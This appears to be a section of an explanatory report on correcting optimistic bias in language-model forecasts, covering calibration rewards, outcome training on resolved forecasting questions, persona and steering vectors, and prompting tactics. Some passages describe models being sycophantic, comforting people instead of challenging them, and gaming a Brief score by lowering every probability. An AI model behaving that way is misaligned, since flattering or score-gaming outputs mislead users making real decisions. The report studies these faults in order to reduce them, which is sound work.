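Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. The calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, and accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.21 after training with the new one. The improvement carried over to new subjects, though an error of 0.21 is still large.

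Two later methods build on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because the rewards for accuracy and calibration can conflict.

These methods deal with a model's confidence in its own answers. Training on real forecasts is closer to what correcting optimism requires. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a model with the log score on events with known outcomes. In tests that included 293 Metaculus questions, the model's forecasts were more accurate and better calibrated than those from prompting alone, even with much larger models. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained an open Qwen model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search for news published before each question's cutoff. The model's calibration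 improved by 30% to 40%, and it finished 0.002 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses each outcome to score forecasts from several earlier dates, which would suit a war that people ask about every month.

Outcome training should correct pessimism as readily as optimism, but it has two weaknesses. The Brier score barely penalises a small bias, so training does little to remove it. And if most events in the training set didn't happen, a model can improve its score by lowering every probability, which would make it more pessimistic about ceasefires and more optimistic about avoiding recessions. Asking about each event and its opposite would prevent this.

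A single outcome is also a noisy training signal. If a war with a 10% chance of ending ends, the model is rewarded for whatever reasoning predicted peace, good or bad. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that this can encourage reasoning that rationalises the outcome. The effect should average out over many wars, but any one year's questions cover only a few.

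### From numbers to prose

A model that gives more accurate probabilities won't necessarily write more accurate prose. Damani and colleagues rewarded models for their numerical confidence estimates, but most people who ask about a war read prose without percentages. The shop chatbot's claims became much more optimistic while its probability estimates changed less, so correcting the estimates might leave the claims unchanged.

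Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in advice. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a situation called for comfort, challenge or practical help. The probe was right 65.4% of the time, averaged over the three categories, but the model's replies took the right approach 30.8% of the time. Where a challenge was called for, the probe was right 75% of the time and the replies 5%. After the two-step training, the replies were right 44.9% of the time, although the probe did no better than before. The training seems to have changed how the model used the information more than the information itself.

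A probe can find information that a model never uses, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, it is a reason to reward the prose directly, as Band and colleagues did when they scored paragraphs by the forecasts a simulated reader made from them. The same method, applied to resolved forecasting questions instead of trivia, would penalise "peace is within reach" whenever it led readers to expect a peace that didn't come, and would also penalise a bleak paragraph that led them to expect a war to continue when it ended.

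### Turning optimism down inside the model

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Lambert describes persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct a model to write some replies that show a trait and others that don't, and record its internal activity during each. They then subtract the average activity for replies without the trait from the average for replies with it, which gives a vector, or direction, in the model's internal activity. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting one should weaken it. Developers can also monitor the trait by measuring how strongly a reply's activity points in that direction.

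In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits, including optimism, in two open models. Without steering, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 76.0 out of 100 for optimism, and the strongest steering raised the score by only 10.3 points. The model therefore seems fairly optimistic by default, although it also did the grading. Zeng and colleagues didn't systematically steer traits downwards, so their study doesn't show whether a vector can remove optimism.

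An optimism vector may also mostly control tone, since it comes from replies that a model wrote on request to sound optimistic. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model towards joy or anger changed its tone so clearly that three human raters never confused the two. The joyful text stayed fairly coherent, scoring 8.45 out of 10, while the angry text scored 2.43. This suggests that steering in a negative direction may reduce coherence more, although anger is different from gloom. To find out whether steering affects forecasts, researchers would have to ask the steered model for the probabilities of good and bad outcomes.

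Steering a model towards one behaviour often changes others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models and scored the replies for 67 behaviours. They found side effects in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs of a steered behaviour and another behaviour, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Some effects depended on which behaviour in the pair was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A developer who used steering to make forecasts more cautious could end up with answers based on less evidence.

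Before any steering, Ong and colleagues predicted whether a large side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and they were right in 68% to 78% of cases. Developers can at least use such predictions to decide what to check.

Another option is preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training so that training shifts the model's weights less toward that trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested this on data that taught models traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Preventative steering preserved coherence but only partly suppressed the traits. Ordinary steering, applied to the original models while they generated text, brought every trait below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except in one Llama model, where suppressing hallucination reduced it to 40%. The two methods started from different models, so this isn't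 a direct comparison.

Removing a fault doesn't create the corresponding skill. When Kumar and colleagues steered a model against sycophancy, the share of warranted challenges rose only from 16% to 20%. A steering vector built from examples of constructive challenge raised it to 39%, though unwarranted challenges also rose, from 1% to 5%. If optimism behaves similarly, a vector that distinguishes accurate forecasts from inflated ones would be more useful than one based on gloomy and cheerful replies.

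For now, using the optimism vector for monitoring may be safer than using it to alter the model. Kumar and colleagues found that comforting replies that ignored the person's ability to choose scored higher on the vector than the average human reply. A developer could use such scores to pick training examples for people to review.

### Changing the question

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change their prompts. The best-supported change is to include a base rate, because the models in Cho and Koshiyama's study repeated a stated rate accurately. But the choice of rate can largely determine the answer. Suppose 10% of all long civil wars end within a year, but 25% of those with talks under way do. It is safer to give the model both figures than only one, and to ask it to justify which it chooses and any departure from that rate.

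A familiar way to check a plan is to ask first how it could fail. For example, before asking for a forecast of peace talks, a user can ask the model to suppose that the talks have collapsed and explain why. This should bring up evidence that a hopeful answer would leave out. The chatbots IFIT tested named many more dangers when a prompt told them to.

The same step can make a forecast too gloomy. A single discouraging sentence lowered estimates in Cho and Koshiyama's tests, and a page of imagined failures could lower them further without adding any evidence. A fairer procedure is to ask for the failure case and the success case in separate conversations, request a forecast in each, and compare them. If the forecasts are 5% and 30%, the user learns that the model's estimate depends heavily on the order of the discussion.

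Making a model generally more fearful is a poor way to correct its optimism. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), prompts that induced fear often made models extremely averse to risk, and Qwen3-8B almost never accepted a gamble. The harsh prompt in *SoundnessBench* similarly led models to reject most of the sound proposals along with the weak ones.

Cho and Koshiyama recommend checking a model's bias separately for each kind of task. Separating the forecast from the advice also helps. A user can first ask for a probability, a deadline and the main evidence on each side. The user can then restate that forecast, ask what to do, and tell the model not to change the probability without new evidence.

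The final reply to the family deciding about their lease could give a 10% chance of peace this year, advise keeping the lease for now, and name the ceasefire guarantee as the thing to watch. It could then be as warm and encouraging as they like about the reopened roads and the relatives they may be able to help this winter.
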